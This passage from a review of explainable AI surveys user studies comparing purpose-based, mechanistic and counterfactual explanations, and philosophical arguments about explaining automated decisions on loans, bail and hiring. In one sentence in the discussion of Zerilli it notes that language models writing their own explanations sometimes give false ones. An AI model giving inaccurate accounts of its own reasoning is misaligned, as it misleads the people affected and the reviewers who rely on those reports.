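value of the explanation in use = 0.59 − 0.56 = 0.03

The highlighting therefore provides half of the value that an explanation could still add. The researcher can estimate the first two figures before showing anyone an explanation, and if there is little value left to add, there is little point in running the study. The figures depend on the payoffs. If doing no biopsy were worth 0.85, even a shadow wouldn't justify a biopsy, and the X-rays wouldn't help with this decision.

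Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that the highlighting would be useless to a perfectly rational doctor. The system computes it from the X-ray and the prediction, both of which the doctor already has, so it adds no information about the patient. It helps only people who would otherwise miss something. The consultant, however, hasn't seen the delay record, so an explanation that cites it gives her new information.

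Researchers applied the measure to an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the prediction alone, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlighting for comparison, a researcher would have credited the whole 10-point gain to the content of the explanation. In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations made almost no difference. Researchers could have used the measure to predict this, because most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgments already contained.

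The method needs a correct answer and a payoff. It would suit a study of loan applicants deciding what to change before they apply again, but not a study of people who are merely curious.

### Common traps

When explanations differ in length as well as type, people may prefer one for its length rather than its type. In the bookshop, the mentalistic robot's first reply runs to about 40 words, while the mechanistic robot's is a line of numbers. Matching the lengths in advance is safer than correcting for them afterwards, which is hard to do because the appeal of simplicity varies. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni found that people relied partly on simplicity when explanations differed in what someone liked, but apparently not when they differed in what someone knew.

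The wording of a question can presuppose the kind of answer it gets. When a user asks the mechanistic robot "What is your goal now?", it replies "My goal is to arrive", which is no longer a mechanistic explanation. Human participants are just as easy to steer. "What was the robot trying to do?" leads them to give a goal, and "What made the robot do that?" leads them to give a cause. Even "why" isn't neutral, since adults mostly take it as a request for a purpose when the question is about an artifact. Thellman and colleagues translated "disposition" with a Swedish word that can also mean a personality trait, so the robot's lower ratings may only show that students didn't want to credit it with a personality. A researcher can check for such effects by wording the question differently for different groups and comparing the results.

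Many studies ask people to read vignettes, which are short written scenes, instead of using a real system. Wang and colleagues asked participants about a kitchen robot, but none of them had to wait while it talked or hear it explain itself many times. Someone reading a vignette about a missed meeting also loses nothing if the explanation is wrong. For a booking assistant, the better evidence is what travellers do after reading an explanation, such as keeping the ticket, changing it or asking again.

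Finally, researchers may treat a high rating as a sign of understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the study of when to claim a pension, people were as satisfied with the software when its explanations were empty as when they were informative, but they made worse choices with the empty ones. A test of understanding needs a question that people who have understood would answer differently from those who haven't. For example, researchers could ask travellers which train the assistant would book if the 8:00 became punctual. A traveller who understood that the delays mattered will predict the 8:00, and one who gathered only that the assistant picks early trains will predict the 7:10.

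## What experiments have found about preference, understanding and trust

The most direct comparison of purposes, mechanisms and counterfactuals comes from a study of driving, which used explanations that ordinary people wrote. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 people in the United States watched short animations of traffic and explained what a blue car did. In one of the 14 scenes, the car turns right at a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. Each writer saw seven scenes and answered four prompts about each one. One prompt asked only for a description of the car's actions. The other three asked for explanations:

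- Purpose: why did the car take these actions over different ones to reach its goal?
- Mechanism: how did the scene influence the car to take these actions?
- Counterfactual: what changes to the scene would lead the car to act differently?

Another 382 people rated the explanations but not the plain descriptions. Each watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it on scales from 1 to 5. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single measure of quality. Answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts scored an estimated 0.09 and 0.10 higher on this measure than answers to the counterfactual prompt (95% confidence intervals 0.05 to 0.13 and 0.05 to 0.14), after allowing for differences between raters, scenes and individual explanations.

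Both advantages are small, and the ratings of two answers to the same prompt could differ far more. For the scene at the crossing, one writer answered the purpose prompt by saying that the car was obeying the law and keeping the pedestrians safe, and got an average rating of 4.8. Another answered the same prompt by saying that the car just followed the directions, and got 2.06. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, but the counterfactual answers were rated lowest even though they were the longest, averaging about 25 words.

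### Why the case for purpose is weaker than it looks

The purpose prompt did no better than the mechanism prompt, so the case for explaining by purpose rests on a correlation. Raters judged how far each explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. This rating predicted quality better than any other feature they rated, even among answers to the mechanism and counterfactual prompts.

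But each rater supplied both judgments, and someone who likes an explanation may give it high marks for everything. Quality ratings also rose with the number of causes an explanation mentioned and with how much it said about other road users and the road layout. Comparing the prompts gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled them. Raters found the answers to the purpose prompt more purposive but scored them no higher than the mechanism answers. Raters also valued information about other road users, and the answers to the purpose prompt contained less of it, which may have cancelled out any benefit of being more purposive.

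The mechanisms cited in this study were also things on the road, such as the pedestrians, rather than the scores and circuits that a mechanistic explanation of software would cite, because the writers knew nothing about the car's software. A human driver could give the same facts as reasons for stopping. Most answers (73%) contained at least two kinds of explanation, and 38% of the plain descriptions used purposive phrases such as "in order to". The study is good evidence that people readily explain a car's actions by its purposes, but it doesn't show that they would dislike an account of its software.

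Unlike the other two prompts, the counterfactual prompt required writers to change the scene, but raters judged the results as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did. "If nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" follows the prompt but leaves out the purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can change the action instead: if the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians. This version makes the purpose obvious. The low scores therefore count mainly against counterfactuals that change the circumstances.

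Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the writers that the blue car was self-driving and called it simply a car for the rest. The label made no difference to how good or how purposive raters found the explanations, and the data favoured a model without the label by about 50 to 1. However, the raters' questions always mentioned a self-driving car. We can conclude that people explain the two kinds of car in much the same way, but not that they would rate an explanation the same if the driver were human.

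### Beliefs and goals together

A reason explanation can cite a belief as well as a purpose. Kopecka and colleagues compared the two in a survey of 468 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. Seven explanations cited a belief, seven a goal and seven both, and seven only restated the action. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 7, so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49.

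| Explanation | Median total | Average per explanation at that total |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Action restated | 20 | 2.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between beliefs and goals. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's total for the restated actions, to allow for people who rate everything highly, beliefs scored slightly higher than goals.

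The combined explanations also contained more information than the others, so people may have preferred them for that reason rather than for the mix of belief and goal. An explanation with two beliefs would have been a fairer comparison. The survey still supports the advice to give both a belief and a goal when there is room. It is less useful for choosing between the two, because both did well and the gap between them was small.

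The survey didn't confirm Kopecka and colleagues' expectation that people who were anxious about the robot would prefer explanations that gave goals. Among anxious people, all three kinds of real explanation had a smaller lead over the restated actions, and the lead shrank about equally for each. People who considered the robot more autonomous gave slightly higher ratings to explanations that contained beliefs. Each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale went with about half a point more on the 49-point total. A designer would gain little by tailoring explanations to differences this small.

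### When more information does harm

Winikoff tested his algorithm for explaining the actions of BDI agents. It can give a full explanation, with all the factors behind an action, or a contrastive one, with only the factors that separate the action from a foil. He analysed answers from 104 people, after excluding 57 who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. They read three scenes about a pancake robot and three about a rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for each scene side by side and said which they preferred.

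People preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two scenes and the full explanation in the next two. Neither was significantly preferred in the fifth, and opinions were polarized in the sixth. Mismatched foils, as with the pancake robot's spatula, may explain part of this pattern.

Contrastive explanations raised trust even though people didn't consistently prefer them. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 among people who had received contrastive explanations and 3.0 among those who had received full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Yet the two groups gave their explanations similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

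The third and fourth scenes show the opposite combination. People preferred the full explanation, but these were the only two scenes in which it left people less confident in the system than no explanation did. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given readers more to disagree with, which would be useful if the system had made a mistake, but Winikoff regarded these systems as trustworthy.

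Winikoff also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendation. Those researchers wondered whether telling people things they already knew had put them off. If so, when the assistant explains the 7:10 to the consultant, it should leave out her meeting's starting time, which she already knows.

### Experiments that favour counterfactuals

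Counterfactuals have done much better in some other experiments. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), an app judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. It might tell a man that he is under the limit but would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty stomach. People found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones, and their own decisions about driving agreed better with the app's advice after they read counterfactuals.

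The evidence from automated buildings is more mixed. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang interviewed 17 of their personal contacts about six confusing scenes in a home or office. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, a meeting room is locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 in the morning, and the counterfactual was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later.

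Participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also ranked them last more often. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation told them how. They found the causal explanations much clearer (an average of 4.24 out of 5, against 2.94 for counterfactuals), but considered the content of the two about equally useful (3.53 and 3.65).

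The participants were 17 acquaintances of the researchers, so these results are hints at best. Some of the paired explanations also differed in how much information they gave. When a speaker failed to turn on, the causal explanation was that "no rule was executed", while the counterfactual was that the speaker would be on if there were no meeting. Only the counterfactual mentioned the meeting, so participants who preferred it may just have wanted to know what was wrong. The low clarity ratings may also reflect the fixed template used to produce the counterfactual sentences.

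Most counterfactuals describe a single alternative, for example that a house would have been worth 50,000 less with 90 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI system. One group saw only the system's predictions. A second group also saw the contribution of each feature, a third also saw a single counterfactual, and a fourth also saw an interval counterfactual.

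Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. In a later round, people in the interval group also chose more often to let the AI estimate the price for them, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. No type of explanation was significantly better than another, so the results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations. Single counterfactuals may have helped too, since their advantage over no explanation was close to significant (p = 0.079).

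### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what listeners can do with the answer. Someone watching an animated car can't change anything and mostly wants to make sense of what it did. Someone using the alcohol app may be deciding whether to drive, and an office worker in a dark room wants to get the lights on.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people in the US one of six written scenarios, among them a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations. Overall, people preferred a "complete" explanation that listed all the causes. The exception was the refused loan, where they preferred a counterfactual about the income and employment that would have secured the loan, and a comparison with someone who had got one.

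Other comparisons did nearly as well as the complete explanation when they suited the question. When a navigation app predicted a late arrival, people liked a comparison with their usual trip on a day without snow. When a medical system reported a high risk of heart disease, they liked a comparison with a patient at lower risk. These results fit the idea that a good contrast matches the alternative the listener has in mind, since someone who normally arrives on time will wonder what is different today.

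A counterfactual also has to suggest a change the listener can make. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others for careless answers. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that a person could make the suggested change, and trust that the change would bring about the promised result. The feasibility finding would count against telling the loan applicant with three missed payments that he needed a clean record.

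The kind of system may matter as well. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a self-driving car as an agent and so want to know its goals, whereas an app that compares a blood alcohol level with a limit is simple enough to understand as a rule. This is plausible but untested, since the studies differed in many other ways. Researchers could test it directly by giving both purpose-based and counterfactual explanations of the same system to people who only watch it and to people who have to act on its decisions.

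The experiments also differ in what they compared and measured. Gyevnar and colleagues asked for opinions of different explanations, whereas Röber and colleagues measured errors, in pounds, dollars or euros, with and without explanations. An explanation can easily be better than none but no better than another, and it can reduce errors even if people don't like it.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

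People can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it, so satisfaction ratings are not a reliable measure of understanding. Warren and colleagues had people use an app similar to the alcohol app and then predict its decisions. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more when it gave them, but both kinds improved their predictions by about the same amount.

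Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve their predictions of the system. In another experiment they cite, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust in the model. People who understand a system better may also see its faults, so they won't necessarily trust it more.

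Röber and colleagues tested understanding in a separate round. After 20 houses with predictions and explanations, people saw another 20 without them and guessed both the real price and the AI's prediction. Those who had received explanations guessed no better than those who had received none. The interval counterfactuals had helped people use a prediction they could see, but there was no sign that people had learned how the system worked.

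Even "understanding" can be too broad a measure. Winikoff describes an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's actions didn't improve people's understanding compared with plain answers to "why?", but did make them better at working out who was accountable for a collision or a near miss. An investigator might need that, while a passenger might care more about predicting when the car will brake.

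One reason for the gap between liking an explanation and learning from it is that people judge their own understanding poorly. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. Their ratings were high at first, fell sharply after they tried to write a step-by-step explanation, and fell further after a practical question such as how to pick the lock. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

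Cadario and colleagues found that the illusion of understanding is harder to dispel for AI systems than for doctors. People who tried to explain how a doctor recognises a possibly cancerous skin blemish realised that they understood it less well than they had thought. Trying to explain how an AI system does this had a weaker effect. A user who sincerely reports in a survey that she now understands the system may therefore be wrong.

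People also like explanations that agree with what they already believe. When Ahn and colleagues asked participants to give reasons for their rankings, 135 of the 698 mentioned a particular fact that they thought important or irrelevant. In the loan scenario, they often named income or employment. One participant wrote that being out of work was the critical problem and that no other reason mattered. Participants mentioned particular facts much less often in the medical scenarios, which they knew less about.

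This kind of preference can lead people to favor a false explanation. An applicant refused a loan may well prefer "your income was too low" to the true reason because it sounds like something lenders care about. Domnich and colleagues also cite work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when the added causes were untrue. A company that chose between explanations only by customer ratings could end up favoring those that were plausible and long.

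A designer should therefore use ratings only to choose among explanations that have already been tested and found true, and should measure separately whether the chosen explanation improves people's decisions.

### What talk of minds does to the user

An explanation that mentions what a system "wanted" or "believed" may also affect what users think the system is. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on general descriptions of language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 people in the US without special knowledge of AI watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos were based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and described how they produce text (physical stance). Another presented them as tools and described which tasks they suit (design stance). The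 third presented them as companions with intentions of their own (intentional stance).

Participants then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A statistical analysis sorted these into three groups, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | After the companion video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 (everyone else) |
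| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 (everyone else) |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 (everyone else) |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 (everyone else) |
| Trust in the models' output | 4.31 | 4.77 (after the tool video) |

The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to language models. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so people were drawing conclusions of their own. But the video didn't make people trust the models more, and trust was highest after the tool video. Compared with seeing no video, the tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

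Despite its name, the emotional group included "having intentions" and "holding beliefs", and it got low ratings even after the companion video. Participants gave high ratings to the cognitive group, which included "knowing things" and "remembering things". People apparently find it natural to explain a machine's behavior by its goals without seriously thinking that it has any. They may also accept "the assistant knew that the 8:00 is often late" more readily than "the assistant believed that the 8:00 would be late", though participants in this experiment didn't rate sentences like these.

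Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. People answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again increased the mental capacities that people attributed to language models, but it had no clear effect on how much they relied on Theta. People gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen.

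The machine video did make people less likely to accept an answer when Theta contradicted itself. They accepted 57% of these answers, compared with 62% for all participants. They accepted consistent answers at least as often as everyone else, so the video seems to have made them more alert to contradictions, not more suspicious in general. Using Theta also undid part of the companion video's effect. People who rated the models' cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave lower ratings than people who rated them beforehand.

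Attributing a mind to an AI system is different from trusting it, and how the two relate depends on which mental capacities people attribute. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish experience, which includes emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, which includes reasoning and planning. According to the summary in *The Embodied Hijack* of a preregistered experiment, people's attributions of mental states predicted their trust in a model's advice differently from their judgments of its intelligence. Researchers who ask only how human-like an assistant seems would mix the two up. An explanation that raises trust by making a system sound competent has a different effect from one that makes it sound as if it has feelings, and researchers should measure these effects separately.

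A video of several minutes about companionship is a much stronger influence than the word "wanted" in a single sentence. But someone who uses an assistant every day may read hundreds of such sentences, and Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one video. To measure the effect of the wording itself, researchers would have to give people the same explanations with and without mental verbs over weeks of ordinary use.

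Mentalistic wording could also affect whom people blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company might describe an accident as if the car had acted like a person, to draw attention away from its designers. In a hypothetical accident, "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" would make the car the one to judge, while "The developers set the car to brake only when it was 90% certain of an obstacle" would point to a decision that someone can be asked to justify.

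## Explaining decisions about people: folk psychology or scientific model

When software denies someone a loan, bail or a job, that person needs an explanation good enough to judge the decision and perhaps contest it. Researchers disagree about what form the explanation should take. Some would explain the software's decision as people explain a human official's, by citing its beliefs and goals. Others would explain it as scientists explain a natural phenomenon, by describing the software's parts and the rules they follow. Several philosophers start instead from what the listener needs to understand or do.

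### The case for folk psychology

The simplest argument concerns the audience. De Graaf and Malle made it in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), and Miller builds on it:

1. People assign human-like traits to artificial agents.
2. They will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.
3. Explanations that take account of people's expectations work better.
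4. So builders should start from the way people explain things to each other.

The first two steps have good support for robots and self-driving cars, whose movements people can watch, but less for credit scores. In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, people considering a refused loan mostly wanted to know what would have got it approved, which can be explained without mentioning the software's beliefs. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because people can expect and enjoy a false explanation. These doubts don't undermine Miller's conclusion, because he recommends human explanation only as a starting point, which leaves open whether a given explanation is true.

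Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on what people expect. He asks what someone needs in order to assess whether a decision was justified, and he reasons from the job the machine is doing:

1. A system that scores prisoners or job applicants does work that a human official used to do. The same standards should apply to both unless there is a reason for different ones.
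2. Officials explain their decisions by beliefs and desires. A judge was lenient because she believed that the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. We generally accept this as enough to assess the decision.
3. A deep neural network is opaque in the same way as a human brain. In both, a great many processes act at once, and no simpler description captures how they produce a decision.
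4. So an explanation by beliefs and goals is normally enough for the machine too.

Zerilli's account needs only something that plays the role of beliefs when we predict what a machine will do. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. He describes a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and estimates the risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are those facts and generalisations from its training, such as that a prisoner over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Someone who knew a few such rules could predict that the network would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old, with a first offence scoring 7, as low-risk. The network's only goal is to assign risk scores, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial.

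His other defense of these explanations, which does not rely on human precedent, is that they are short and let people predict what the system will do. A town council that limits the height of buildings could publish scans of its members' brains during the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded most members. Prediction can also test an explanation, because if a factor really produced a decision, we should be able to predict the same decision from it when the events are replayed.

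An explanation can pass this check and still reveal a bad decision. Researchers found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures in its training data showed snow. The explanation "There was snow, so I concluded it was a wolf" is short, predicts the network's answers and shows that nobody should trust them.

But the comparison with officials sets a low standard. People often cite the wrong causes of their own choices, as the shoppers did with the stockings. Zerilli grants that nobody may be able to measure how faithfully officials' reasons reflect their motives, and he asks only that machines do no worse. We can rerun a network a thousand times with one fact changed, which we can't do with a judge, so we needn't settle for what a judge can offer. One program may also score every prisoner in a state, and a hidden error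 would affect all of them. Zerilli calls his rule a presumption that other considerations can outweigh, and these two points seem to be such considerations.

Some of his supporting claims also need care. He says a US risk tool with 137 inputs turned out to be predictable from a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions. The study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, instead showed that a model with only those two inputs predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Two equally accurate models can still give the same prisoner different scores. Zerilli also assumes that machines have no hidden motives, so we can take their reasons in good faith. This is reasonable for a scoring network, but a language model doing the same job might write its own explanation, and such explanations are sometimes false.

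Zerilli concedes the most important difficulty, which is that if brevity and accurate prediction are what matter, an explanation that has both is acceptable whether or not it mentions beliefs. "The system believed you were a bad risk because you had missed three payments" predicts no more than "three missed payments brought your score below the threshold". His argument is a good one for short, tested explanations, but it gives little reason to prefer the vocabulary of folk psychology.

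### When a short account is not enough

Zerilli lists several situations in which people need to know more about how a system works:

- The short account doesn't predict the system's decisions reliably. This can happen when many inputs matter about equally, since a short list would leave some out and a complete one would no longer be short.
- The system is so simple that what it does hardly counts as deciding. We can then expect a full account of its workings, which is usually easy to give. He makes an exception for low stakes, since nobody who settles a trivial matter by tossing a coin asks for the coin's trajectory.
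- The reason is clear but makes no sense. One system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The probable explanation is that doctors treat such patients more aggressively.
- The system has malfunctioned, or its developers want to control or improve it.

The asthma case is the most troubling for automated decisions about people. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their "low risk" would be withholding the treatment that had made the risk low. Neither an accurate report of the system's reason nor a complete description of its calculations would reveal this, so somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma. Zerilli points out that in other cases nobody can explain the correlation. A reviewer then can't tell whether the decision was justified, but it would be rash to dismiss the finding just because it is surprising.

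### The case for a scientific form

Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, propose treating an AI system's output as a physical phenomenon that the user has observed and wants to understand. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two people who discuss a picture of a cat share a great deal of knowledge about how people recognise cats. A user and an AI system don't, so the user may need to hear how the system reached its answer.
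2. Scientific explanation already provides a general way to describe how unfamiliar things work.
3. An explanation in this form can therefore suit any AI system, and the user can keep asking questions until satisfied.

They borrow a scheme from James Overton, who sorted the contents of scientific explanations into five categories. The last column of the table applies his scheme to the invented loan rule.

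| Category | What it covers | In the loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements and records | An income of 40,000, three missed payments, a score of 14 |
| Entities | The particular things that the data describe | The lender's program and this applicant's file |
| Kinds | The types these things belong to | Scoring programs of this design |
| Models | Rules for how things of a kind behave | The scoring formula |
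| Theories | General principles behind the models | The statistical method that produced the formula |

An explanation links an item in one of five categories to an item in the same or another category, which allows 25 combinations. Suppose students add acid to water and the pH falls from 7 to 5. "There are more hydrogen ions in the water" explains the data in terms of entities, while "pH is minus the logarithm of the hydrogen ion concentration" explains the data in terms of a model.

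Tuckey and colleagues wrote software that stores such links and answers questions about them. A user can ask about a value and learn which parts of the system influenced it, then ask about one of those influences and get the rule behind it. If the lender used this software, the applicant could ask why he scored 14 and hear that his income and missed payments determined the score. If he asked how the missed payments affected it, he would see the formula.

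This works for a rule with two inputs, but one of the published examples is a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 input units, 30 middle units and 10 output units. A user who asks why a middle unit is active can get 784 answers naming an input unit and another 784 naming the strength of a connection. From each answer, the user learns only that the input unit or connection took part in the calculation, and all the answers have the same priority. The user would have a correct description of the network but still not know why it classified a 4 as a 9.

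Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge that learning an algorithm doesn't by itself make a user trust the result. They also assumed, but hadn't tested, that people without technical training would be receptive to scientific explanations. A scientific explanation isn't necessarily accurate, either. For their other example, a program in the logic language Prolog, they deliberately simplified their description of the software's reasoning.

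### When a plausible reason hides the real one

Critics of short, reasonable-sounding explanations worry most about discrimination:

1. Such an explanation picks out a few factors that make sense to the listener.
2. The system may rely on a different factor that usually occurs together with these, such as a postcode that stands in for race.
3. The explanation can then fit most decisions while naming the wrong factor.
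4. So the person affected can't tell whether the system discriminated against them.

Zerilli replies with a counterexample. A model scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. Race itself isn't an input, so an explanation that cites it is somewhat misleading. But if the explanation predicts the scores accurately, Zerilli still considers it valuable, because it captures a real pattern that partly results from discrimination. He thinks an explanation isn't misleading just because it simplifies the model or doesn't match it perfectly.

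This reply depends heavily on the test. Suppose a bail tool gives a high rating to everyone from one district, where most residents are Black, and the court tells defendants that the ratings reflect previous arrests.

| Number of defendants | From the district | Previous arrests | Tool's rating | Rating the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| 45 | No | No | Low | Low |
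| 5 | No | Yes | Low | High |
| 5 | Yes | No | High | Low |

The explanation predicts 90 of the 100 ratings correctly. Zerilli asks for accuracy "significantly better than chance" and no worse than that of human officials' explanations, and 90% would probably pass. But the explanation is wrong about all ten defendants for whom arrests and district predict different ratings, and only those ten cases could reveal the error. His reply therefore works only if testers deliberately look for such cases, rather than testing the explanation on whichever defendants happen to come before the court.

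A scientific explanation wouldn't solve the problem alone. A complete and accurate account of this tool would include the check on the defendant's district but nothing about race. To recognise the discrimination, a reader would also have to know who lives there. The objection therefore applies to anyone who gives only the formula, as well as to anyone who gives only a plausible reason.

### Understanding without a true explanation

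Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks that researchers are looking for something a black box can't provide:

1. In the philosophy of science, an explanation has to be true.
2. A true explanation of a single decision would trace its causes through the model, and for a deep network nobody can do this.
3. People can understand something without a description that is true in every respect. An underground map distorts distances, but passengers understand the network better because of it. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although that physics is strictly speaking false.
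4. So researchers should aim for understanding, and a simpler model that approximates the black box can provide it.

Páez wants the simpler model to match the original closely enough for its purpose, to come with a clear statement of where it fails, and to be comprehensible to the people who will use it. He doesn't think predicting decisions from inputs is enough. A person who can do only that has accepted the model as an oracle. They can't tell whether the pattern will hold for new kinds of applicant, or work out who was at fault when a decision does harm.

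The second step is too strong. Páez points out that developers build randomness into training, but this doesn't stop anyone from studying the finished network. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a language model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and it answered "Sacramento", they learned something about what caused its answer. A lender can also rerun a model with a clean record to show that an applicant would have got the loan. A complete explanation of a large network still isn't possible, but few applicants would want one.

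Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximations against critics who call them rationalisations. One group of critics described their apparent advantage as "fool's gold". Fleisher restates the criticism as an argument:

1. The explanatory model computes something different from the original.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding of the original.
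4. So these explanations don't give much understanding.

He accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

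Fleisher compares such models with LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a loan application and runs the original model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. This sum misdescribes the original model in ways that can help the applicant. It is simple enough to follow, gives unimportant inputs zero weight, and focuses on small changes, which the applicant is more likely to be able to make.

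The comparison is useful but limited, because physicists know the conditions under which the gas law fails, while someone reading a LIME explanation often doesn't know where the approximation stops working. For example, if the lender's real rule ignored all income above a limit, an applicant who relied on the explanation could raise their income past that limit without improving their chances. Fleisher is defending what such methods could achieve, and he concedes that they often disagree, that adversaries can exploit weaknesses in some of them, and that successful uses may be rare at present.

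He is stricter about justifying a decision to the person it affects. If a lender says it refused a loan because a low income indicated a risk of default, low income must really have driven the decision. Otherwise the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. This is compatible with his defence of false models, because a false model can lead to a true statement. A weighted sum may be the wrong description of a neural network but still correctly indicate that missed payments lowered the applicant's score. The lender can use the weighted sum to find that statement and then check it on the network itself.

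### Design choices that an explanation leaves out

Both sides usually take the system's inputs and purpose as given. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) returns to Nora, the rejected job candidate, and develops her earlier argument that such design choices help explain the result. She distinguishes six kinds of explanation. The examples in the table follow hers, with some details added.

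| Kind of explanation | What Nora might learn |
|---|---|
| Representational | The software described her only by age, education, gender and time in her last job |
| Training data | It learned from the records of applicants under 24 |
| Mathematical and optimality | Its designers set it to find people who were unlikely to leave |
| Correlational | Short spells in earlier jobs went with a low prediction |
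| Causal | Her ethnicity lowered her score |
| Example-based | Aron, who had a similar CV but had stayed longer in his job, was successful |

Most technical methods supply the last three kinds, but the first three can reveal faults that the others miss. Kasirzadeh cites a system for allocating healthcare that used the predicted cost of patients' care to measure how much they would benefit, with unfair results for Black patients. Telling one of these patients "Your predicted costs were low" would have been accurate, but it would have concealed the questionable decision to measure benefit by cost.

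Values also affect whether an explanation is acceptable. If Nora hears that the software rejected her because she is a woman, the explanation may be true and clear, but she has good reason to reject the decision. Comparisons with other people, such as "With John's age and salary, you would have got the credit card", are easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh is wary of them because a company could use them to hide the main factors.

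Kasirzadeh wants regulators, ethicists and social scientists to have access to all six kinds of explanation where the stakes are high, since different people need to question different assumptions. She allows shorter explanations where this can be justified. The framework doesn't determine which of the six kinds Nora should get, so it is more useful to an auditor than to someone writing to her.

### Reasons for the person who has to decide

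Sometimes the listener is the official who must accept or overrule the software. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose software ranks job applicants, and April, a Black applicant whom it ranks low. They argue that Herbert needs the software's reasons:

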